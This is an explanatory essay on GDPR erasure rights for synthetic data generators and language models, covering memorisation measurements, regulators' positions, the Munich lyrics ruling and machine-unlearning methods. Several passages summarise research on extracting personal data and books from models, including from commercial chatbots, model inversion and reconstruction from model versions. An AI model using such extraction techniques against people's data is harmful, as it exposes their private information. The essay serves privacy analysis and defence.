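Suppose the hospital deletes Maria's row but keeps the generator, arguing that it contains only statistics. In the Bayesian network, those statistics include the length of stay of 40-year-olds with her disease, which describes only Maria. The CNIL notes that some models explicitly contain training data in their parameters, and that people can then exercise their rights over the parameters directly. Nobody can read Maria's data directly from a neural network's parameters in this way, but it may still appear in the synthetic rows the network generates.

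The CNIL holds that the right to erasure applies to a model that is not anonymous, and that a controller that still has the training data should consider retraining the model unless this would be disproportionate. It is hard to argue that retraining a generator fitted to 10,000 rows is disproportionate, because researchers routinely fit hundreds of them for one experiment. Retraining a language model fine-tuned on private letters takes more computation, although the hospital would only have to repeat the fine-tuning.

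If the hospital has deleted all its source rows, it can't refit the generator, so it must either delete the generator or show that it is anonymous. Its argument for anonymity is strongest if the generator was fitted with differential privacy, a small ε and categories taken from outside the source rows. The same argument covers every table drawn from the generator. Testing one synthetic table proves little about a generator that can produce thousands more. Ganev and De Cristofaro therefore want the assessment to start with the generator, and they consider distance tests unsuitable for assessing it.

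### When the table has trained another model

The firm has now used the synthetic table to train its program for predicting readmissions. If the table was anonymous and the firm used no other patient data, the right to erasure does not apply to the program, because the program cannot reveal more about Maria than the table did.

If the table was not anonymous, the program trained on it may or may not retain information about Maria. Generating a table and then training on it often weakens the traces of a person's record. Meeus and colleagues found this for text, where much of what the model had memorised never reached its output. Testing it here would require fitting the generator without Maria's record, drawing a new table, training the program on that table and checking whether its conclusions about her change. The hospital and the firm would have to cooperate, because the hospital has the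 records and the firm has the training program.

If the firm's program does depend on Maria's data, the firm also has to retrain it on the new table, because regenerating the table doesn't change the program's parameters. The hospital's duty to notify recipients matters here because Maria may not know that the firm exists. But the firm could not tell whether its program is affected from a notice saying only that a patient has left. The hospital should also send the new table and say whether the old one failed its tests.

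### Replacing real data with synthetic data

The EDPB recommends that developers who scrape the web for generative AI consider synthetic data before they collect personal data, and afterwards replace some or all of the real data with it where feasible. It also mentions synthetic data as a possible less intrusive way to reach the developer's goal, which matters because a company can rely on legitimate interest only if no equally effective and less intrusive method is available. The advice does not ban real data, and the Cologne court accepted that synthetic data was not a reliable enough alternative for Meta.

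A synthetic data generator has to learn from real people's records. Under the EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation, making personal data anonymous is itself processing and needs a legal basis, as well as an exception under Article 9 if the data is sensitive. If anonymisation is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose as the earlier processing, the controller can presume that the earlier basis covers it. A hospital that uses treatment records to make synthetic data for a software firm has changed the purpose and would have to justify the new use separately. It must also tell patients that it will use their data in this way.

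Replacing scraped web text with synthetic text may change very little. A company that has a language model write its training texts avoids scraping forum posts itself, but the model's developer probably scraped them earlier. If the developer scraped Maria's post, she has to find that developer and complain to it instead. The EDPB's scraping guidelines acknowledge that personal data is hard to delete from a trained model, and this also applies to the model that writes the training texts.

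Ganev and De Cristofaro cite research by Whitney and Norman on how synthetic data can help companies get around consent and obscure where data came from. The US Federal Trade Commission relies on a lack of consent when it asks for a model to be deleted, so a company that trains only on synthetic data becomes harder to pursue.

The advice is still sound when it reduces the number of organisations that hold real records. If the hospital fits one generator and gives 20 firms a well-tested synthetic table, Maria's row has to be deleted from one place instead of 21. The advice also works when the generator doesn't learn from individuals, for instance if engineers write its rules from published statistics, though such data will be cruder. Maria's best opportunity to object comes before the hospital fits the generator. The hospital could give her time to do so by announcing the date a few weeks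 ahead, as the CNIL recommends for training in general.

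## Whether a trained model still holds personal data

The company that trained a language model on Maria's forum post can delete the post from its crawl and keep the model. Her right to erasure extends to the model only if the model contains personal data about her. European authorities have disagreed about whether a language model can contain personal data. The dispute is partly legal, but much of it depends on what researchers have extracted from models.

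### How a model keeps a text without a copy of it

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The probability that it will write a whole passage after a prompt is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens:

Pr(passage) = Pr(token 1) × Pr(token 2 after token 1) × Pr(token 3 after tokens 1 and 2) × …

If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 50%, it will write the passage about once in a million billion attempts. If training has raised each probability to 99%, it will write the passage 60% of the time. The parameters together make each word likely to follow the ones before it, although no single parameter contains a word of the text.

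A model can also retain a fact without retaining its original wording. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, defines personal data in a language model as an association, recoverable by querying the model, between a person, a property and a value. If the model can answer that Maria lives at number 12, it has retained her address, even if it never reproduces her post. Most experiments look for exact wording, so they miss facts retained in this way.

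### Repetition, rarity and size

Repetition makes memorisation more likely because training on each copy of a text adjusts the parameters to predict it slightly better. Rarity also makes it more likely. A model can predict an ordinary sentence from patterns learned elsewhere, but it can't predict a phone number that way, so it can reduce its error only by fitting that particular number. The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists repetition and rarity as signs that a model may contain personal data, along with a large number of parameters relative to the training data.

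An unusual detail that occurs only once may still leave almost no trace in the model, since a single pass over a document barely changed the probabilities in Banaei and colleagues' experiment. The details most at risk of being retained are both unusual and often repeated, such as an email address at the foot of hundreds of messages.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, measured how model size affects the reproduction of personal data in the Pythia models, whose training data is public. They checked 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from that data by hand. They gave each model up to 80 tokens that preceded each item and counted how often it reproduced the item exactly.

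| Parameters | Email addresses | IP addresses | US phone numbers without country code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% |

Across all types, the rate rose from 2.7% for the smallest model to 13.6% for the largest. A model with 2.8 billion parameters did as well on email addresses as the largest one, so the increase was not steady.

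A model can memorise only a limited amount. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which contains no patterns to learn, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites one of about 2 bits, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates about 0.8 bits from experiments with random labels.

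At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of a web crawl. Morris and colleagues also found that once a model's capacity is full, it starts to generalise and memorises less of its particular examples. If a short post takes 200 bits beyond what the model knows about the language in general, the model would have room for 144 million such posts. It therefore can't have kept the whole crawl, but it could have kept Maria's post.

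### What proves that a model memorised something

In 2021 Carlini and others extracted hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, some of them rare and sensitive. Two years later Nasr and others extracted training text from ChatGPT despite its safety training. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers later began measuring how many attempts an extraction takes. They have also begun to ask how often a model would produce the same words without having memorised them.

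*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The researchers took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the model's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. Given the beginning of a passage, the model completed the next ten tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages. The researchers put the rate for unseen passages at 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens to complete, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the supposedly unseen passages turned out to be text in the model's training data.

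It is hard to tell whether a model has memorized the details people most want erased, because those details are short. A diagnosis fits easily into ten tokens, and a model that correctly completes a sentence about a person's illness may just have named a common disease.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, think that earlier studies greatly overestimated the risk because their prompts gave away much of the answer. They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers when given the text that preceded them. By their measure, the prompt gave away 90% of an address that the model got right, usually because it contained the person's name, compared with 50% of one it got wrong. Many of the correct phone numbers followed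 a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When they excluded items that overlapped heavily with the prompt, the success rate fell to almost zero.

The prompts used by Subramani and colleagues could contain such clues too, so their 19.6% for email addresses is probably too high as a measure of memorisation. But Luo and colleagues' method excludes every address that resembles its owner's name, even though a model may have memorised an address that it could also guess. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) avoided clues by using prompts that mentioned nobody. After 5,000 of these prompts, the model GPT-J-6B had produced an average of 374 different email addresses that appear in the Enron emails in its training data. It may have guessed some of them by combining a common name with the company's domain. Luo and colleagues also tried prompts without names and found very few real details. One possible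 reason for the difference is that the same addresses recur throughout the Enron archive.

### How much people can get out of large models

Cooper and colleagues also examined whole books in Llama 3.1 70B, whose parameters Meta has published. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in a newer book by the same author that the model could not have seen. By this standard, the model had memorised more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%) and just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%). For *We Were Eight Years in Power* the share was 31.3%, and for *Killer Instinct* it was close to zero.

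Much of this text is out of reach in practice. If a passage has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 10⁻²¹, the highest of the thresholds for the four books, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a budget of 100,000 attempts per passage, someone could expect to recover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. The researchers therefore suggest calling a text extractable only if the model has memorised it and someone can generate it with a realistic number of attempts.

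The GDPR has a similar test, which considers the means of identification that are reasonably likely to be used. But counting attempts understates the risk from a published model. Anyone who has the parameters can calculate the probability of a particular sentence without waiting for the model to write it. Suppose Maria's former partner has a list of 20 towns where she might live. He could calculate the probability of the same sentence with each town in it and see whether one is much higher than the rest. He would still need to allow for some towns being more common in text than others, but he would not need a thousand attempts, let alone 10²¹.

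Safeguards in commercial products reduce extraction but do not prevent it. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four products in August and September 2025. In one run per product, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They did not need to bypass any safeguards in Gemini or Grok. Most of their experiments with eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

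The book experiments show that a model can hold long texts and that a commercial product may release them. They are weak evidence of how often this happens to something a private person wrote once, because passages from a famous novel appear on many websites, while Maria's post may appear on only one.

### From attacks on models to the Hamburg argument

Lawyers were discussing whether a model can be personal data well before chatbots were common. *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) started from two kinds of attack, membership inference and model inversion. In model inversion, someone who already knows a few things about a person uses the model to estimate other details about them from the training data. One group of researchers had inferred patients' genetic markers from a model that calculated doses of a blood thinner. Another had reconstructed faces from a face recognition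 system so well that people could pick the right person from a line-up 95% of the time.

Veale and colleagues compared a model that is vulnerable to inversion to a pseudonymised dataset, which is still personal data. In their analogy, the model is the coded data and what the attacker already knows is the key. The analogy is imperfect, since a real key recovers every record exactly, while an attack on a model produces estimates. Some of these estimates may be just as accurate for patients who were never in the data, in which case the attack has revealed a general medical pattern rather than anything about a person's record. Veale and colleagues also said it was unclear how well such attacks work in practice, and they knew of none outside research.

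Hamburg's data protection commissioner came to the opposite conclusion in a discussion paper of July 2024. Before training, a program cuts text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and the model keeps numerical relations between them. The commissioner argued that neither the tokens nor the relations contain information about a particular person. On this view, storing a language model does not involve processing personal data, so people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself.

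The argument about fragments would apply equally to a text file, which is a series of bits that mean nothing on their own, yet nobody doubts that a file can contain personal data. Whether a model holds personal data depends on whether someone can turn its stored numbers back into information about a person with reasonable effort. The commissioner's better argument was that extraction can take a disproportionate amount of work and that a model may produce a real detail by chance. The results of Luo and colleagues support this for most of the phone numbers and email addresses they tested. But this argument depends on the particular model and person, so it can't justify a rule for all language models.

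### The EDPB's test for models

The EDPB rejected such a rule five months later, after Ireland's DPC had asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that it isn't. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and encoded information can still relate to a person. Authorities have to examine each model, and it is anonymous only if two things are insignificantly likely, given all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

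- that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

Both conditions must hold for every person whose data was used in training. Some models can never meet them, such as one trained on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

The controller has to supply the evidence that a model holds no personal data. This can include how it selected its sources, whether it used differential privacy, the ratio of training data to parameters and the results of attacks on the model. Passing a test shows only that the model resists that attack. The required level of testing depends on access, so a model that anyone can download needs more testing than one that a few employees use. If the documentation doesn't convince the authority, the authority can find that the controller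 has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

A company with a large language model will find it almost impossible to meet this standard, because it would have to rule out the extraction of data about millions of people it cannot list. The CNIL says that language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures. The EDPB's approach fits the experiments better than Hamburg's, but it leaves companies to handle requests when nobody can say for certain whether the model contains the person's data.

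It also leaves open what a model's status as personal data means for a single person. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model that has memorised identifiable data must count as personal data. If the model has memorised only a politician's biography, the GDPR applies to it, but it may contain nothing about Maria to erase.

### How the CNIL would examine a model

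The CNIL recommends starting with simple attacks and moving on to harder ones. In its example, a hospital trains a language model to help doctors write reports, first on public text and then on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries make the model output personal data from the public text, so the model is not anonymous. The hospital can stop there and treat the medical data as equally easy to extract, or keep testing to find out whether the medical reports are at risk.

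*Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) reports the same difficulty. It presents a way to train a model on health data so that it does not memorise identifying details, but concludes that the resulting model is not anonymous, because the base model could still reproduce personal data from its earlier training. A hospital that adapts someone else's language model therefore can't make it anonymous just by protecting its own patients' data.

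The CNIL also distinguishes between a model and the system around it. A provider may build a model that contains personal data into a system so well protected that using the system falls outside the GDPR. The provider must always support this claim with attack tests, and users must not be able to access the model itself. The exemption covers only the use of the system, so the provider remains subject to the GDPR because it still has the model. If someone later extracts personal data from a model that its provider considered anonymous, the provider may have to report a data breach within 72 hours. It is not necessarily at fault if its analysis was sound and the attack was unforeseeable.

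The company may tell Maria that it cannot find her in its model. The CNIL accepts that locating a person's data in the parameters is usually impossible, and suggests that she provide prompts that reveal her data. This is a lot to ask of someone who may never have used the model, and the company can investigate much more easily. If it still has her post, it can calculate the probability the model assigns to it and compare that with the results for similar posts the model was not trained on, as Cooper and colleagues did with Wikipedia. If the result is unclear, the CNIL advises telling her that the model may have memorised her data. Suitable tools are still scarce, and the CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced a project with three partners to develop one for auditing models.

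### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

A German court has decided that a language model can contain a text, although the case concerned copyright. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of nine well-known German song lyrics in response to simple prompts. The Regional Court of Munich largely upheld GEMA's claims on 11 November 2025, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

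The court compared the lyrics with the chatbot's answers and concluded that the models had memorised them. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, and held that it did not matter that the models store them only as probabilities. The headnotes to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) explain that a memorised text is a copy because it has a physical form in the model and people can make it perceptible indirectly. Among legal scholars, Förster (2026) cites Hofmann, who finds the reasoning convincing at its core, and Peukert, who objects that the parameters do not represent any particular work.

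If a court accepts that probabilities can contain a song, it is hard to see why they could not contain a paragraph about a person. The ruling thus undermines Hamburg's claim that numerical relations between tokens hold no content. But copyright protects the wording of a text, while the GDPR protects information about people in any wording. A model that gives Maria's address in its own words has disclosed her personal data without copying her post. Under the GDPR, the effort needed to extract the data also matters, and the Munich court had an easy case because simple prompts were enough. Its argument from length would also not help Maria if she only wants one address removed.

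The judgment isn't final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and the appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno (*KI-Urteil*, 2026). The Suno judgment was not final either. The CJEU may ultimately decide the copyright question, but its ruling would not determine what counts as personal data.

### Statements that were never in the training data

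A language model's output can also include claims about Maria that appear nowhere in its training data. If a user asks about her job, the model may generate one that often appears with the other details in the question, and the answer may be right or wrong. The information can also come from outside the model, because many chatbots search the web or a separate database before they answer. The CNIL warns that people may then wrongly believe the model contains their data. If the information came from a database, Maria has to contact whoever is responsible for it.

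An answer about an identifiable person can be personal data even if it is false. The CNIL said so in its 2024 guidance and discussed two difficult cases. If a user pastes another person's messages into a chatbot and asks it to guess that person's illness, the user is responsible for the answer because it is based on the user's own input. If a model writes a story with a character who happens to share a real person's name, whether the story contains personal data depends on the case. The 2026 version omits this passage but still lists false accusations of a crime as a reason to object.

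It is harder to say whether a model contained a false statement before anyone asked for it. A model can produce a sentence about anyone whose name a user types in, including people born after its training ended. If every possible answer counted as stored data, every language model would contain personal data about everyone, even a model trained on no personal data. The EDPB avoids this by limiting its test to people whose data the developer used in training. For those people, the wording is ambiguous. In one paragraph, the EDPB requires that no output relate to them, which would rule out even invented statements. Its conclusion refers only to the likelihood of obtaining personal data of the kind that someone might extract from the model. The wording in the conclusion makes more sense because it ties a model's status to what the model has retained.

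Comparing models trained with and without Maria's post separates the two cases. Suppose the chatbot wrongly says that Maria was convicted of fraud. If a model trained without her post makes the same claim, the post did not cause it, and removing the post and retraining the model would not help her. The claim is still personal data, and she can demand that the company stop its chatbot from repeating it.

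## Retraining and unlearning with a guarantee

If a trained model retains something about Maria, the most reliable remedy is to delete her record from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. The new model can't memorise her record because it isn't in the training data. Researchers therefore judge faster methods, which they call machine unlearning, by how closely the resulting model matches a fully retrained one.

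### What full retraining costs

The developer has to start from fresh parameters, because Maria's record influenced the old ones. It also has to repeat any earlier step that used her record. Shrishak points out that retraining assumes the developer still has the training data.

Small models are quick to retrain. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) trained a simple handwritten-digit classifier in 15.6 seconds and a small neural network that reads house numbers in about an hour and a half. The hospital's two-parameter formula would take less than a second.

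Large language models are a different matter. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that makes

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If one chip manages 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes 4.4 million chip-hours and costs about $9 million. With 16,000 chips, it would take eleven days. The company would then have to repeat the later training that turns the model into an assistant, as well as its safety tests. The leading companies' newest models probably cost many times more to train.

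Retraining costs $9 million whether the company leaves out only Maria's posts or those of 5,000 people, so if 5,000 people share the run, it costs $1,800 each. The CNIL accepted such batches in its 2024 guidance, and according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, it still does. In the 2024 guidance, the CNIL also said that the extent of the retraining could be a reason to use the GDPR's two-month extension. To stay within the resulting three months, a company would have to retrain about four times a year, and people would have to accept the old model in the meantime.

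### Retraining only part of the model

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated", that limits how much a developer has to retrain. The developer divides the training data at random into shards, with each record in only one of them, and trains a separate model on each shard. To make a prediction, the developer runs all the models and takes the majority answer. When Maria requests erasure, the developer deletes her record from its shard and retrains only that shard's model, because the others were never trained on her record.

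Unlearning is exact when the resulting models have the same distribution as models trained without the person's record from the start. Nobody can confirm this from the parameters, because training is partly random and runs on different data can produce the same parameters. The guarantee comes from the procedure, so a supervisory authority would have to inspect the developer's code and training logs to verify it.

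The saving depends on how many shards the requests hit. With S shards of equal size, a random request misses a given shard with a probability of 1 − 1/S. For K requests, the expected share of the data that needs retraining is therefore about

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ

With 20 shards and ten requests, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, which is about eight shards.

| Requests in the batch | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of the data |
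|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8 | 40% |
| 20 | 13 | 64% |
| 60 | 19 | 95% |

If the developer handled the ten requests one at a time, it would retrain a shard ten times, which is as much work as retraining on 50% of the data. A batch with more than about three requests per shard takes almost as long as full retraining.

Slicing shortens retraining a little further. The developer divides each shard into slices, adds them one at a time during training and saves the parameters before each addition. To delete Maria's record, the developer retrains from the copy saved just before her slice was added. On average, this makes retraining for a single request at most 1.5 times as fast. It also takes a lot of storage, since 20 shards with 50 slices each require 1,000 saved copies.

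Bourtoule and colleagues tested this arrangement on several datasets. Retraining was 4.63 times as fast for eight deletion requests on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on images of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, retraining was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests. The share of images whose correct category was among the five best guesses fell by 19 percentage points because each model had been trained on too few examples of each category. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes recovered some of the lost accuracy.

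Predictions for rare cases get worse for the same reason. Only Maria and Paul have her disease, so if the hospital split its table into 20 shards, at least 18 of the models would train without any examples of it. Those models would outvote the one or two that had trained on a case.

A developer that can predict who will request erasure can put those people's data in a few small shards, so that most requests affect only the same few models. But Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this may make predictions less fair. If people from a minority are more likely to request erasure, grouping their data together means that most of the models are trained on little of it.

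### Why shards suit language models poorly

A language model needs a very large and varied collection of text, so each shard's model would probably be much weaker than one trained on everything. The company would also have to run 20 models instead of one for every answer. Bourtoule and colleagues did not test language models, but their ImageNet results are not encouraging.

Copies of the same text increase the amount of retraining. If five websites carried Maria's post and the copies fell into shards at random, her request alone would affect four or five of the 20 shards on average. The company could keep duplicates together, but it wouldn't know that the neighbour's post about "the woman at number 12" belongs with them. With millions of people in the data, the company could easily receive more than 60 requests in a quarter, and the shards would then save almost no retraining. A company also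 cannot apply the method to a model it has already trained in the usual way.

A developer could leave the large model unchanged and split only the data used to adapt it to a particular task into shards. Bourtoule and colleagues tested this with an image model trained on ImageNet. With ten shards for the new task, accuracy was only about four percentage points lower than without shards. This approach would suit a hospital that adapts a public model to its patients' scans, but it would not remove a forum post from the public model.

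### Faster deletion for particular models

Some models allow exact deletion with much less work. A nearest-neighbour model keeps the training records and compares each new case with them, so deleting a stored record removes it from the model. Shrishak reports that researchers have also developed efficient methods for decision trees, which store statistics at each branch that can be corrected when a record is deleted.

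*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) was one of the earliest general treatments of unlearning. One of the researchers had received an email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical data on half a million volunteers, saying that some participants had withdrawn and their data should no longer be used. Thousands of models had already been trained on the Biobank's data.

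Ginart and colleagues worked on k-means clustering, which sorts records into k groups, each centred on the average of its records. The program assigns every record to the nearest centre, recalculates the averages and repeats both steps. Removing one patient's record changes an average, which may move other patients' records to different groups and change further averages.

One of the two solutions is to round the centres to a grid after each step. Suppose a group has 1,000 patients with an average stay of 5.2 days, and the program rounds to the nearest half day. Without Maria's nine-day stay, the average is 5.196, which still rounds to 5. If this is true at every step, the program would have produced the same centres without her, so they don't need to change. The program checks this from saved intermediate results and starts again only if a rounded value would have been different, or if it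 had picked her record as a starting centre.

The other solution, which resembles SISA, splits the data at random, clusters each part and then clusters the resulting centres. A deletion affects only one part and the final step.

The researchers simulated 1,000 deletions on each of six datasets with 12,000 to one million records. Rounding was 2 to 584 times as fast as retraining after each deletion, and splitting was 13 to 71 times as fast. Rounding did worst on images of digits, which have 784 columns. On most datasets, the groups were at most about 12% looser than with ordinary clustering, but on the smallest dataset they were 16% looser with rounding and 44% looser with splitting.

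Efficient deletion does not make a model private. Ginart and colleagues note that even a program that publishes its entire dataset can meet their definition of deletion, because it can publish the dataset again without the deleted row.

### Certified removal

Guo and colleagues relaxed the requirement that the result match retraining exactly. In the notation of the with-and-without comparison, A(D) is the model trained with Maria's record and A(D′) is the one trained without it. M is a procedure that adjusts A(D) to remove her. It achieves certified removal if, for every set S of possible models,

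e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(A(D)) in S] / Pr[A(D′) in S] ≤ e^ε

This is the same kind of limit as in differential privacy, but it applies only after a deletion. Until then, there is no limit on how much the model can depend on her record.

The procedure makes one correction to the parameters, called a Newton step:

new parameters = old parameters + H⁻¹ × Δ

This is the same calculation as in influence functions. Δ is the slope of Maria's error, plus a small term if the developer penalises large parameters, and H covers everyone else's errors. When training reaches the lowest total error, all the slopes sum to zero. Removing hers upsets this balance, and the correction restores it.

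With H at 9,999, the step gives exactly the hospital's average stay without her. It is also exact for any formula fitted by least squares, which minimises the squared errors. It leaves a small error for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

Even a tiny inaccuracy in the correction can reveal whose data was removed. Suppose Maria were the only patient with her disease, and the model had a parameter for it that would be zero without her. If the correction leaves it at 0.0001, anyone who sees the parameters knows that a patient with that disease was in the data. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term to the total error before training to hide the remaining traces.

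This protection runs out. Each deletion adds a little error, and the program keeps a running total of upper estimates. Once the total exceeds

σ × ε / c

it has to retrain from scratch. Here σ is the size of the added noise, and c is a constant that depends on how small a chance of failure the developer will accept. More noise allows more deletions but makes the model less accurate. Suppose the limit is 2, and deleting a typical patient uses up 0.001 while deleting one with a rare disease uses up 0.1. The hospital could then remove 2,000 typical patients or 20 with rare diseases. The experiments showed the same pattern, in that oddly shaped digits were harder to remove than ordinary ones. Deleting many people in a single step can also use up the limit faster, because the worst-case error grows with the square of their number.

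In one test with a million photographs of places, the researchers accepted a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% so that they could delete more than 10,000 images before retraining. Each removal took about half a second, while retraining took two minutes.

The proof requires a linear model and an error function with a single lowest point, whose curvature does not change too abruptly. Neural networks do not meet these conditions. Guo and colleagues therefore used a network trained on public data to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, and applied certified removal only to a linear model trained on those numbers. They assumed nobody would need to be removed from the public data. But public data can still be personal data under the GDPR, as Maria's forum post is.

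*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) extends the method to logistic regression with as many parameters as training examples, where one Newton step is less accurate. Making both the model and the dataset four times as large halves the error that remains after one step, but cuts the error that remains after two steps to an eighth, so the second step is well worth the extra computation. The extension helps with a genetic model that has thousands of columns per patient, but the guarantee still does not cover language models.

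### Deletion from the whole system

All these methods change only the model, not the rest of the organisation's computers. In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) define deletion for the whole system. They compare a real world, in which Maria gives the hospital her data and later has it deleted, with an ideal one, in which she never contacts the hospital. The deletion succeeds if someone who can examine both the hospital's memory and everything outsiders have received from the hospital would find it practically impossible to tell the two worlds apart.

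This rules out traces of deleted data that would not appear in a perfectly retrained model. For example, a database may mark a row as deleted but keep its contents, or leave a gap that shows how long the row was. Garg and colleagues recommend data structures whose layout in memory depends only on their current contents.

The timing of training can also reveal that someone's data was used. If the hospital trains its model as soon as it has 10,000 patients and Maria is the 10,000th, the model would not exist without her. Even after the hospital retrains on the other 9,999, the model's existence still reveals that she was there. Garg and colleagues solve this by having the system choose at random how many patients it needs before training starts. The hospital also has to check who is making a request, since otherwise a stranger could read Maria's data before she deletes it.

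The strictest consequence is that an organisation that has shared Maria's data can no longer return the world to the state it would have been in without her. Garg and colleagues therefore offer a weaker version that lets the organisation share data with others that also delete properly.

Removing someone's data from a published model can reveal that data, because people can compare the old version with the new one, as they can with a published table. Grasshoff and colleagues cite attacks that used two versions of a model to reconstruct deleted training data with high confidence. Exact unlearning does not prevent this, because the old version is still available.

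The definition suits an honest organisation that wants to check its own system. It cannot prove anything to Maria, since a dishonest organisation could keep a secret copy. It is also stricter than the law in some respects. For example, a crawler's list of deleted web addresses is a trace of the people who asked to be forgotten, but most of them would probably prefer the list to having their data collected again.

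### Whether Article 17 gives a right to retraining

Juliussen, Rui and Johansen (2023) argue in *Algorithms that forget* that full retraining is the only unlearning method with a proven guarantee. In the passage that Grasshoff and colleagues quote, they conclude that a request for retraining therefore "has a legal basis in Art. 17" and that controllers should carry it out. Their premise is too broad, since SISA and certified removal also have proven guarantees, but it is nearly true of a language model trained in the usual way.

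The text of the GDPR gives some support to the view that cost does not limit the duty to erase personal data. Article 17 mentions cost only where it deals with informing other controllers, and its exceptions to erasure do not include expense, although lawmakers could have added it.

The CNIL takes a more flexible view. Its 2024 test for whether retraining is disproportionate was to weigh the controller's freedom to conduct a business against the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosing it could do. Its 2026 text gives more weight to the controller's side and lists the computing, environmental, human and financial burdens of retraining. The CNIL's *AI and GDPR* states that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulties may sometimes justify a refusal.

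In the CNIL's example, a public figure asks to be erased from a language model that gives users correct information about public figures' roles. The company may in principle refuse because retraining is very expensive. This is an easy case because the public has an interest in the information and the person's claim is fairly weak. It offers little guidance on a request from a private person whose address is in the model.

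The CNIL justifies the balancing by saying that the right to erasure "essentially results from the right to object". That is true when someone objects to processing based on legitimate interest, but not when someone has withdrawn consent or when the company never had a right to use their health data. In those cases, the controller cannot cite compelling reasons of its own to refuse erasure. The CNIL can still appeal to the principle that data protection must be weighed against other fundamental rights, but a company that broke the law has a weak case for avoiding the cost of correcting the violation.

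Accepting cost as a reason to refuse deletion also creates a bad incentive, because a company whose model makes deletion expensive gets a better excuse than one that plans for erasure. If cost never counted, however, a single request could force a small developer to spend more than it earns. An authority could avoid both problems by asking what deletion would have cost if the developer had prepared for it sensibly.

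### Maria's two models

Under either view in the dispute, the hospital has to retrain its prediction model if the model still reveals something about Maria, because the data concerns her health and retraining takes seconds. It could do this once a month for everyone who has left. It hardly needs SISA or certified removal, which would make the model's predictions less accurate to save a negligible amount of computing time.

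Juliussen and colleagues would require the company to retrain the language model. Under the CNIL's approach, the result depends on the risk to Maria. Disclosing her address could be dangerous, but the model may have retained almost nothing of the post. If the company's tests show that the model gives her real address a much higher probability than other addresses, refusing to retrain is hard to defend unless the company can reliably prevent disclosure another way. If the tests find nothing, the CNIL would probably let the company keep the model for now.

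Neither approach works well if the company treats each request separately. It can't start a new training run each time one arrives. But if it always weighs $9 million against one person's interest, it will refuse almost everyone, even if thousands of people have asked. It makes more sense to compare the cost with all pending requests together, and to count only what the company would not have spent anyway. Developers replace their models regularly, and leaving Maria's post out of the next training run costs next to nothing. The remaining dispute is then how long the company may keep using the old model.

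The next model is free of the influence of Maria's post only if the company trains it from scratch. Grasshoff and colleagues describe models that learn continually, with each version building on the one before. The post can keep influencing new versions of such a model long after the company has deleted it from its data.

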